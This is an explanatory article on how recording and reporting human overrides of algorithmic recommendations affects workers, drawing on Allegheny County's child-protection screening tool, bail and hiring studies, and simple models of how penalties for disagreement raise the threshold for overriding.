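# How Monitoring Human Overrides of Algorithmic Decisions Changes Worker Behaviour

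## Overriding an algorithm, and keeping count of it

Override monitoring means recording when employees depart from an algorithm's recommendation and reporting those decisions to someone who can affect the employees' standing, pay or job. It can occur in any organisation that uses software to score or sort cases but leaves the final decision to a person, such as a child-protection agency, insurer, court, hospital or retail chain.

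A *recommendation* is the decision or score that an algorithm proposes to a person who has authority to decide otherwise. An *override* is a decision that departs from it. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that a worker, team or manager overrides, and *adherence* is the share that they follow. A shop manager who receives 200 suggested orders from stock software and changes 30 of them has an override rate of 15% and adherence of 85%. When the recommendation is a quantity, someone also has to decide how large a change counts as an override. The override rate includes both *corrective* overrides, where the recommendation was wrong, and *mistaken* ones, where it was right.

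### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

One of the best-documented examples comes from the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services describes the software as supporting professional judgment rather than replacing it.

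State law requires the county to investigate reports that allege abuse as the statute defines it. For other reports, most of which allege neglect, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which starts an investigation, or "screen out" the report, which ends the matter at the hotline. The tool applies only to this decision. These discretionary reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

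*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the procedure in full; Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. A call screener reviews the allegation and the family's records, then runs the software. It uses county data about everyone named in the report, including earlier referrals, court and jail records and the child's birth record. It estimates the risk that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. (The first version, which the county replaced in November 2018, also estimated the risk of a further report.) Each child in the home gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest.

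Predicted risk rises very unevenly along such a scale. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere, gives the predicted chance of removal as under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Even at the top score, about half of the children are predicted to remain at home.

The software sets a default decision for some reports, depending on the score and the children's ages. The thresholds have changed over the years; these are from *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screen displays "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "screen in". If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the screen displays "low-risk protocol" and the software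 sets the decision to "screen out". For all other reports, the screen displays the number and the software sets no default.

The default for high-risk reports is harder to override than the default for low-risk ones. A supervisor must explicitly approve screening out a high-risk report, as Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, but not screening in a low-risk one. The supervisor must also give a written justification for screening out a high-risk report, and the county documents and reviews these overrides, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

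Suppose a report concerns two children, one with a score of 12 and the other with a score of 16. The screener sees a 16, which is high, but finds the allegation too thin to justify an investigation. The supervisor agrees, and they screen the report out. Although they have set aside a high score, the records show no override, because the software proposed no decision. If the second child were 14 years old and had a score of 18, the same decision by the same two people for the same reason would be recorded as an override, with an approval and a written justification.

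Unrecorded decisions of this kind were common. According to the county's own figures, between December 2016 and November 2018 staff investigated only 47% of the reports that the tool rated high but did not flag for a default. They also investigated 31% of those it rated low, which carried no default at the time either.

A whole office can leave the score out of its decisions in this way. In late 2017 the hotline was short-staffed and overwhelmed with calls, and screeners began sorting reports into three piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. A week or two later, some reports in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high-risk scores. The county had no monitoring for this, frontline managers did not report it, and the department writes that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". Counting overrides would not have helped much, because screeners sorted the reports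 before there was a score to override. The county later gave supervisors a way to track how long each report waits for its score and its decision.

The flagged reports do have an override rate. Staff investigated 61% of them between December 2016 and November 2018, which puts the rate at 39%. The county gives 63% investigated for the tool's first full year. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found 66% up to December 2017, after leaving out families already under investigation. The county's 2024 research summary also cites 2018 work by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode only about a quarter of the mandatory flags. The override rate therefore ranges from roughly 25% to 39% for one hotline and one version of one tool, so a reader needs to know the months and exclusions behind a figure to interpret it.

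The figure is also old. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) reports that the probability of investigation for high-risk children rose substantially under the second version of the tool and the policy changes around it. But supervisors still override the defaults "regularly", according to the 2024 summary.

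### Forms of monitoring, from a log to a target

Organisations that keep such records use them quite differently. The table lists these arrangements from lightest to heaviest.

| Form | Who sees the figure | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A log nobody reads | In practice no one, unless a complaint or an audit sends somebody to look | Reconstruct a past decision |
| A required reason | Whoever opens the case file | Question the reasoning in that case, or sort many reasons to look for patterns |
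| A supervisor's approval | The worker's direct superior, one case at a time and before the decision takes effect | Refuse the override, and form an opinion of the person asking |
| A report by team | Senior managers, and often the teams themselves | Ask a team to explain its rate, retrain it, or change the algorithm |
| A ranking of managers | Senior managers and the managers on the list | Single out individuals for praise, pressure, bonuses or promotion |
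| A target backed by discipline | Line managers and the personnel department | Warn, penalise or dismiss a worker who misses it |

The order depends on what someone who sees the override figure can do to the worker, not on how much work the monitoring creates for the worker. Writing a justification may take an employee ten minutes, whereas being ranked takes no time. A log that nobody reads or a written reason that stays in the file does not count as override monitoring as defined above, because the information reaches no one with power over the worker.

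Ohio's child-welfare software requires workers to give a reason when they override a calculated risk level, but not when they accept it. On the Ohio SACWIS *Policy Override (family assessment) screen*, the worker answers "yes" or "no" to an override, and a "yes" opens a list of reasons and a narrative field. The worker can edit the entry until the family assessment is approved. The help page also mentions "mandatory" policy overrides. The agency's own rules may therefore require some overrides, and a count that mixes these with discretionary ones will misrepresent how often workers choose to depart from the score.

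Allegheny combines several of the lighter forms: a written justification, a supervisor's approval and a later review. It is less clear who is making the override. Before the tool was introduced, screeners gathered information and supervisors decided. Afterwards, screeners began to recommend a decision, which the supervisor "approves or changes", according to Hornby Zeller Associates' outside evaluation of the rollout, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). When a flagged report is screened out, the screener may have proposed it and the supervisor has authorised it, so the override could be attributed to either of them. The data behind the impact evaluation identify both people on every report, so the county could calculate an override rate for each, but this is not evidence that it ranked anyone.

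Rankings are a form of *peer comparison*, which means showing workers or teams how their rate compares with that of others. A *deviation target* is a stated limit on how far or how often decisions may differ from the algorithm's output. The nearest thing to a target in the Allegheny documents is a recommendation by Hornby Zeller Associates that the county develop benchmarks, partly to increase the staff's use of the tool. The recommendation attached no penalty to them.

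One form of monitoring can easily become another. A log becomes a ranking when a manager sorts it by name, even if nothing changes on the worker's screen.

### Three reasons for counting

One reason organisations give for counting overrides is to find faults in the algorithm. Experienced staff have information that the software lacks, so if they keep rejecting its output for one type of case, the output may be wrong. In Allegheny, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs during the tool's first year and a half, and the screen displayed a wrong score for some reports. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores. Staff had overridden the mandatory flag, by not investigating, on 34% of all the reports that carried it and 43% of those that carried it in error.

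That gap is modest, and the researchers could see it only because they knew which scores were wrong. Still, someone looking for faults in the algorithm would want to find this sort of pattern, which takes a breakdown by type of case; staff names add little. The county also lets workers report scores that look wrong to them, which provides the same information without waiting for an override.

Another reason to track overrides is to find poor judgment among staff, which requires recording who made each override. The manager compares each person's override rate over a similar mix of cases and looks closer when a rate is unusual. In its 2024 summary, Allegheny announced plans for a more careful approach than comparing rates. It would give call screeners tailored feedback on situations where their overrides "may either improve or weaken performance". That requires the county to tell corrective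 overrides from mistaken ones, which is much harder than counting them.

Organisations also count overrides to prove that a human decides. Critics of automated decisions want to know whether the person reviewing them has any real say, and the same question arises where the law requires human review. An override rate well above zero is convenient evidence that the reviewer does, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether the individual overrides were good decisions.

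In the Allegheny *Frequently-Asked Questions*, the county interprets two nearly identical figures in opposite ways. Asked whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score", the county replies that supervisors have full discretion, and cites as evidence that staff investigated just 63% of the flagged reports in the first full year. Later in the document, it treats the 61% figure as a sign that staff agree with the tool too seldom. It describes the default and the written justification as "nudges", finds that they produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and says that it is considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores.

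The county's explanation fits neither reading well. Many of the flagged children were older, and the allegations about them did not seem to screeners like abuse or neglect. Their scores were high because they had long histories with child protection and other services. Hospital data confirmed that such children faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. So the risk estimates may have been sound, and an investigation may still have been the wrong response. The county wondered whether it should steer these young people towards other kinds of help. *Better Together?* notes that a child with a long history will probably score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect under state law.

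That explanation is more informative than either reading because it separates the prediction about the child from the proposal to investigate, which the default had combined. A supervisor can accept the prediction and still reject the proposal. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that many studies in this field treat adherence as a synonym for trust. But a screener may trust the tool to measure long-term risk and think that something else matters more in the case at hand.

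People also interpret a change in the override rate differently depending on which of the three reasons they have for counting. The 2023 evaluation suggests that Allegheny's rate fell after 2018. Someone looking for faults in the algorithm could conclude that the second version was better. A manager worried about staff judgment could credit the new policies. Anyone relying on overrides to show that humans make the decisions would have less evidence than before.

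An organisation that counts overrides to find faults in its algorithm needs staff to override whenever they have good grounds for doubt. If managers also judge staff by that count, staff have a reason to let doubtful recommendations stand, which makes the faults behind them harder to find.

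## What an override rate shows about the quality of decisions

When staff stop overriding an algorithm, the organisation's loss depends on how good their overrides were. If most were mistaken, decisions improve. The override rate does not show how good the overrides were, because it counts corrective and mistaken ones alike and changes with factors the staff do not control.

### Two teams of equal skill

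Suppose two teams use the same software, and someone later establishes whether each recommendation was right. Both teams override 60% of the wrong recommendations and 4% of the correct ones. But the software errs in 5% of team A's cases and 15% of team B's, perhaps because team B handles more unusual clients.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 150 |
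| Corrective overrides | 30 | 90 |
| Mistaken overrides | 38 | 34 |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Share of overrides that are corrective | 44% | 73% |
| Wrong decisions left after the overrides | 58 | 94 |

Team B overrides almost twice as often as team A, and its overrides cut its wrong decisions from 150 to 94, because nearly three-quarters of them are corrections. Team A's overrides raise its wrong decisions from 50 to 58, because fewer than half are corrections. Team A is just as skilled as team B, but it has so few errors to find that its occasional false alarms outnumber its corrections. A manager who sees only the override rates will miss this and worry about team B.

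The override rate equals *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *m*, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that staff override, and *m* is the share of correct ones that they override. The manager sees only the override rate, not these three quantities. A rate of 10% could come from a team that picks its overrides at random, so that *c* and *m* are both 10%. It could also come from a team that overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and about 1% of correct ones, if 15% of recommendations are wrong.

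Override rates can vary widely with the type of case. New York City's courts use an assessment that recommended release without bail for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), a news report on research at John Jay College. Judges followed that recommendation about half the time in nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones. A judge who hears mostly violent felonies will therefore tend to have a higher override rate than a colleague who decides cases the same way but hears fewer violent ones.

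The same pressure to override less can also help one team and harm another. Suppose both teams in the example drop half their overrides, good and bad alike. Team A's wrong decisions fall from 58 to 54 per 1,000, and team B's rise from 94 to 122. If the two kinds of error do equal harm, reducing overrides helps only when more than half of the lost overrides were mistaken. Often, though, one kind of error does more harm than the other. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place does five times as much harm as overriding a correct one, overriding is worthwhile as long as more than one override in six corrects a wrong recommendation.

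### How much of a ranking is chance

If a team's true override rate is 10%, the rate observed over its next 100 recommendations will still vary by chance. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation of the observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The observed rate will fall between 7% and 13% roughly two times in three, and 5% or 15% would not be unusual.

Rankings make this worse because they draw attention to the extremes. If twenty teams all have a true rate of 10% and handle 100 cases each, the highest observed rate will typically be around 16% and the lowest around 5%. A manager would see one team overriding about three times as often as another and might ask both for an explanation, although their true rates are the same.

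The true rates of teams A and B differ by 5.6 points. But with 100 cases each, the standard deviation of the difference between their observed rates is about 4 points, so one batch would not reliably reveal this gap. With 1,000 cases each, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points, and the gap is easy to detect.

Judging the quality of overrides takes far more cases than counting them. Out of 100 cases, team A overrides about seven, of which about three are corrective. Seven overrides are too few to distinguish a 44% success rate from a 73% one, and individual workers usually have fewer cases than teams.

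### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even with plenty of cases, someone has to find out which overrides were right. A court eventually learns whether a defendant released by a bail judge missed a hearing or was arrested again, but it never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Economists and computer scientists call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decisions themselves determine which outcomes are seen.

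Outcomes reveal only some mistaken overrides. If a judge releases a defendant whom the software recommended detaining, a new arrest will expose the mistake. But if the judge detains someone the software recommended releasing, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released, so all of the judge's visible mistakes are mistakes of leniency. An employer likewise never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

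*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) worked around this problem for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The software recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall. On those figures, slightly more than half of all overrides jailed someone the software would have released, so there is no outcome to check those overrides against.

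Guessing how detained defendants would have behaved if released cannot make up for the missing data. The researchers tried assuming that none of them would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the software ranged from 0% to 98%.

The researchers first separated skill from leniency, because a judge may agree with the software's ranking of who is riskier but override it because she wants to release more people than its designers did. They compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores instead. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence before the case ends. If a judge differs from the software only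 in leniency, the misconduct rate will be the same under both, but it will be lower under the judge if she ranks defendants better than the software does and higher if she ranks them worse.

Some of the 80% with the lowest scores were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. To do this, they relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random, so that every judge on a given kind of shift saw similar people. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 70% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 15% for the whole group, including those whom real judges detained. The researchers repeated this for many score cutoffs to get a benchmark for each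 judge's release rate.

The method needs random assignment, many decision-makers and an agreed measure of a good outcome, and few employers who count overrides have all three.

### Are overrides usually mistakes?

At these bail judges' existing release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than it would have been under the software's ranking. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the software when they overrode it and 10% did better, and that nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random. The abstract of the paper's version in the *Review of Economic Studies*, a peer-reviewed journal, also gives the 90% and 10% figures.

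The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the comparison is fairer than it would be in sentencing, where judges may weigh several aims. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent ones. Some judges may still have pursued aims the law does not permit. If so, they still did worse by their legal mandate, but poor prediction would not be the only reason.

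The override rate would not have identified the stronger judges, because they and the weaker judges overrode at similar rates, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked alike on paper. The two groups differed in how they used information that the software did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race.

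The researchers also could not confidently identify which judges beat the software. Their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge and a method designed for the purpose, so they report the share of judges who did. A personnel department with only a spreadsheet of overrides is much less able to identify which workers make good decisions.

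In one study of hiring, the override rate did carry information about the quality of decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible, given who had applied and how many places the manager had to fill. This adjustment matters because a manager with only green applicants cannot make an exception.

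The average exception rate was 22%. The researchers compared managers at the same location who hired from similar pools, and found that when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the people they hired stayed 6–7% less time. Length of stay was the main measure of quality because the job had very high turnover. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training. The test had lengthened stays by about a quarter, but locations that made many exceptions gained much less from it.

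In the paper's simple model, some managers make exceptions because they have good private information about an applicant, for instance from an interview. Others do so because they care about qualities that do not matter to the firm, or misjudge what they see. Both groups make more exceptions than a manager with neither the information nor the bias, so you cannot tell them apart from the exception rate alone. But informed exceptions should lead to better hires and biased ones to worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues therefore read the shorter stays as evidence of bias or error, though they do not claim that every exception was a mistake.

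Selective labels limit this study too, since no one knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. The researchers partly filled this gap with data on green applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. These applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, though that estimate is noisy. When the manager had hired a red applicant first, the passed-over greens and yellows stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red applicant.

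The main weakness is that the data contain hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. Managers may also have accepted shorter stays in return for higher productivity. The firms recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and in that group frequent exceptions were not clearly associated with higher or lower output.

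The average override did harm in both the bail and hiring studies. In the hiring study, managers who overrode more often chose worse hires, but in the bail study, strong and weak judges overrode about equally often. So a firm cannot assume that its most frequent overriders are its worst decision-makers. It would have to compare override rates with outcomes in its own work, after adjusting for case mix as the hiring study did.

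*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports on a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it for products in the growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that growing products have a short sales history, so the tool has little data to use and merchants can add more. Banning overrides would have raised average profit but lost the gains on growing products. The override rate for the whole range would not have shown that overrides helped some products and hurt others.

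There is comparable evidence from medicine, where doctors can depart from written guidelines much as workers can override an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, by Abaluck and colleagues. It found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors are unlikely to be careless mainly with their own families, so expertise may explain some of these departures.

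### Information that the software lacks

The bail judges had little chance to learn anything the software had missed. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. Screeners at a child-protection hotline know much more about a case, because they take the allegation and can look through the family's records. A finding that most judges override badly may not apply to screeners.

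The miscalculated scores in Allegheny County allow a rare test of whether staff overrode the right recommendations. As the previous section described, staff overrode the mandatory flag more often when the software had raised it in error. They were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only around 30% of the rest. Staff were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory flag whatever score the screen displayed, even when the displayed score for risk of removal was more than 12 points too low on the 20-point scale.

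Later outcomes suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency went on to provide services to the family in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, and in 15% of the others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the investigating caseworkers do not see the hotline's score, so they were not following it. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody investigated the families whom staff screened out, and the comparison therefore covers only some of the decisions.

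Still, this error was unusually easy to catch. The software had read zeros where the family's history should have been, and the screener could find the correct history in another system. Noticing a missing input is different from knowing that a correctly calculated score is misleading for a particular child. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the screeners had learned to make decisions without a score, and ask whether people hired after the software arrived would do as well. The episode shows that experienced staff can correct such faults when they have independent access to the facts, but it does not give a success rate for overrides in general.

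These results also don't show how staff used the score. They may have considered it and set it aside as implausible, or formed their own view of the family and paid the score little attention. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied this question in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. In a randomised trial, the county let only some teams see a risk score from 1 to 20, and it videotaped meetings shortly after introducing the tool. The researchers analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports, some with a score and some without.

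The researchers found only two instances in which caseworkers changed their decision in response to a high score. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they dismissed it, saying that the software relied too much on a family's past, put too much weight on particular risk factors, or lacked the context. The caseworkers accepted the tool as part of the process, and the researchers found no principled resistance to it. But the caseworkers mostly made the decisions they would have made without it.

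The study covered one county in a transitional period, and the transcripts cannot show whether the explanations were correct. "The software relies too much on the past" may be a sound reason in one case and an excuse in another. Even so, the study makes override rates harder to interpret. If a team forms its view independently of the score, the rate only measures how often its judgment differs from the software's recommendation, so the team could follow 90% of recommendations without the software having influenced any decision.

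### Overrides and racial disparities

People judge overrides by their fairness as well as their accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the staff or the software was responsible for reducing the gap between the rates at which Allegheny County investigates reports about Black and white children.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used data from the tool's first two years to compare actual decisions with those the software would have made alone. The racial gap in investigation rates would have been 20% under the software alone, but was 9% with staff making the final decision. The researchers also observed and interviewed screeners, and concluded that staff had narrowed the gap by considering each report as a whole and adjusting for the tool's limitations.

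Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, object that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the software to decide alone. They compare the period after the tool was introduced with the period before, when screeners relied on their own judgment. By that comparison, the tool reduced the gap in investigation rates by 19%. Among children with the same risk score, it reduced the gap by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%. Among the families investigated, the gaps in case openings and in removals from home also shrank.

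The two findings are compatible because Rittenhouse and colleagues examine what changed when staff received a score, while Cheng and colleagues examine what would change if staff could no longer depart from it. Decisions by staff with the tool can be less unequal than decisions by either alone, and Cheng and colleagues find the combined decisions somewhat less unequal than the staff's earlier ones. Although full automation is hypothetical, Cheng and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to an organisation considering whether to discourage overrides, because each override that staff give up moves the outcome towards what the software would have decided.

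A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better. If one group of children faces more danger, equal investigation rates could leave some of them unprotected, so the comparison among children with the same score is useful. Cheng and colleagues also report that the tool predicted its target outcomes better than the staff did, but the interviews suggest that the staff were aiming at different outcomes. Some of the overrides that narrowed the gap would therefore count as errors by the tool's measure of success.

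Overrides do not always reduce racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with Albright's study of bail hearings, where judges departed from the recommendations in ways that left Black defendants worse off, relative to white ones, than the software alone would have.

### What low rates, high rates and gaps between teams can establish

An override rate is much more informative when the organisation has an independent estimate of how often the recommendations are wrong, for example from an audit of randomly chosen cases. Suppose the audit finds errors in 10% of recommendations and staff override only 2%. Even if every override was right, staff corrected only a fifth of the errors, so the low rate shows that they are missing errors. Without the audit, the same rate could equally mean that the algorithm is accurate and leaves little to correct.

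Now suppose staff override 30% of recommendations and the audit again finds that 10% are wrong. At most 10 of every 30 overrides can be corrective, so at least two-thirds are mistaken. A high override rate can therefore show that staff override too much, but only when the error rate is also known. On its own, a high rate shows that staff use their authority to depart from the software, but the cause may be a poor algorithm, staff who override poorly, or an unusual set of cases.

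The audit has to judge the recommended decision as well as the prediction behind it. An auditor who checked only the predictions could count Allegheny's overrides for older children as mistakes just because the risk estimates were sound.

If two teams handle similar cases, and enough of them that chance is an unlikely explanation, a difference in their override rates can show that they decide differently. That is a good reason to look more closely at both teams, including the one with the lower rate. It doesn't show which team is right, since the strong and weak bail judges overrode at similar rates and the hiring managers who overrode most did worse. When teams handle different cases, as teams A and B do, their rates could differ even if they decide in the same way.

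To find out which team overrides better, someone has to examine the overrides themselves. If a competent reviewer checked 100 overrides from each team in the example, about 44 of team A's and 73 of team B's would be corrective, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Team A would need almost 1,500 cases to produce its 100 overrides, and the reviewer would need a way to judge the overrides whose outcomes nobody will ever see.

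## How disagreeing with an algorithm becomes costly for the worker

A worker may think a recommendation is probably wrong and follow it anyway, because overriding it would look bad. The *reputational cost of disagreement* is the loss of standing that a worker expects from overriding, apart from any harm that a wrong decision does. The worker might expect a worse appraisal, an awkward talk with a supervisor, or a place near the top of a list of frequent overriders. This expectation can affect decisions even in an office where no manager has ever punished an override.

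Having to answer for an override can change a worker's decision without changing what she believes about the case. Suppose software rates an insurance claim as suspicious. The claims handler may look again, change her mind and refer the claim to investigators. Or she may still think the claim is genuine, but refer it because she would have to answer for paying it. Both decisions count as adherence, but her own knowledge affects the outcome only in the first case, where she combines it with the software's rating.

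### How a penalty changes the decision

Suppose a worker chooses between two options, exactly one of which is right, and a wrong decision carries a loss of 1. If the worker thinks the algorithm's recommendation has a probability *q* of being wrong, following it has an expected loss of *q*. Overriding it has an expected loss of 1 − *q*, because an override is wrong only when the recommendation is right. Without a penalty, the worker overrides when *q* is above 1/2.

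Suppose every override, right or wrong, also carries a fixed penalty *k*, such as a mark on the worker's record or the trouble of defending the decision. The expected loss from overriding is then 1 − *q* + *k*, so the worker overrides only when *q* is above (1 + *k*)/2. If *k* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6.

Alternatively, the worker may face an extra penalty only when an override proves wrong. If that penalty is *b*, overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)(1 + *b*), and the threshold is (1 + *b*)/(2 + *b*). If *b* is 1, a wrong override costs the worker twice as much as any other wrong decision, and the threshold is 2/3.

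People may also blame a worker less for a mistake made by following the software. If the blame for following a wrong recommendation is only 1 − *a*, the threshold is 1/(2 − *a*). Halving this blame has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the blame for a wrong override.

| Arrangement | Cost of following | Cost of overriding | Worker overrides when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | *q* | 1 − *q* | *q* > 1/2 | 0.50 |
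| Fixed penalty *k* for any override | *q* | 1 − *q* + *k* | *q* > (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.60 if *k* = 0.2 |
| Extra penalty *b* for wrong overrides | *q* | (1 − *q*)(1 + *b*) | *q* > (1 + *b*)/(2 + *b*) | 0.67 if *b* = 1 |
| Less blame, by *a*, for wrongly following | *q*(1 − *a*) | 1 − *q* | *q* > 1/(2 − *a*) | 0.67 if *a* = 0.5 |

If the worker correctly puts the chance of a wrong recommendation at 60% in each of 100 cases, overriding all the recommendations would leave 40 wrong decisions. With a threshold of 2/3, the worker instead follows them all and leaves 60, despite knowing that most are wrong.

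The two penalties differ most when the worker is certain that a recommendation is wrong. A penalty on wrong overrides, however large, will not deter the worker from overriding it, but a fixed penalty greater than 1 will make the worker follow it.

### What a monthly limit adds

A deviation target can limit the number of overrides per month. Each override then leaves the worker with fewer for the rest of the month, so they have to weigh it against other decisions they might need to override.

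Suppose a worker has one override left. Using it removes an error with probability *q* and creates one with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected benefit is 2*q* − 1. Using it now makes sense only if this benefit exceeds the value of saving it. For simplicity, assume that each future case's *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the last case of the month, a saved override is worth nothing, so using it makes sense if *q* is above 1/2. This threshold is about 0.63 with one more case to come, 0.80 with five more, and 0.87 with ten more.

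A worker would therefore accept a recommendation she considers 75% likely to be wrong if she had ten cases to go, but override it on the last day. A worker who overrides freely in the first week may instead have no allowance left in the fourth, and must then follow recommendations she would have rejected earlier. Either way, the decision about one customer or patient depends on the date and on other people's cases.

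A limit on overrides also affects teams unequally. A 10% limit would not affect team A from the previous section, which overrides 6.8% of recommendations. The equally skilled team B, at 12.4%, would have to give up 24 of its 124 overrides per 1,000 recommendations, although most of its overrides are corrective. Giving up the overrides it is least sure of would do less damage than overriding as usual until it reaches the limit.

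### A model of recommendations that change preferences

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a more general model of the extra penalty for wrong overrides. In the model, a designer decides when an algorithm will recommend a "safe" or a "risky" action, and a decision-maker sees the recommendation before choosing. For a bail judge, jailing a defendant is safe and releasing one is risky. The judge and the algorithm each have some information that the other lacks. The designer and the judge agree on how bad each kind of error is, but the judge also suffers a personal loss from wrongly overriding the recommendation.

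The recommendation then changes both the judge's estimate of the risk and how much risk she will accept. Suppose that wrongly releasing a defendant is four times as bad as wrongly jailing one. A judge who faces no personal penalty will release anyone whose risk is 20% or less. Now suppose that wrongly releasing someone against a recommendation to jail also brings her a penalty five times as bad as wrongly jailing someone. The wrongful release is then nine times as bad for her, so she will release only at a risk of 10% or less.

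McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising this personal loss never reduces adherence and never improves decisions by the designer's standard. Raising it does the most harm when cases are hard to judge, because a decision-maker who is sure of the answer does not expect to be wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, the decision-maker and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1. The risky action turns out badly if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends "safe" if its number is above one half and "risky" otherwise. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the decision-maker and the algorithm would each err in 25% of cases on their own. Together they would err in 12.5%, because the decision-maker would override the algorithm whenever her number was extreme enough to outweigh the recommendation. Very heavy penalties for wrong overrides in both directions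 would make her follow every recommendation, and the error rate would return to 25%.

Giving a recommendation is worse than giving none when the penalty for disagreeing with it is heavy and the decision-maker knows much more than the algorithm. Without the penalty, a recommendation she understands correctly can never make her decisions worse on average, because she is free to ignore it.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two explanations for the personal loss. One is institutional. A bad outcome may lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a decision that went against advice is harder to defend. For example, a manager whose new employee performs poorly has more to explain if a pre-employment test recommended against hiring that person. Because of selective labels, these penalties are often lopsided. A judge may face public anger for releasing a dangerous defendant, but probably not for jailing a harmless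 one. Workers therefore have more reason to fear overriding cautious advice than lenient advice.

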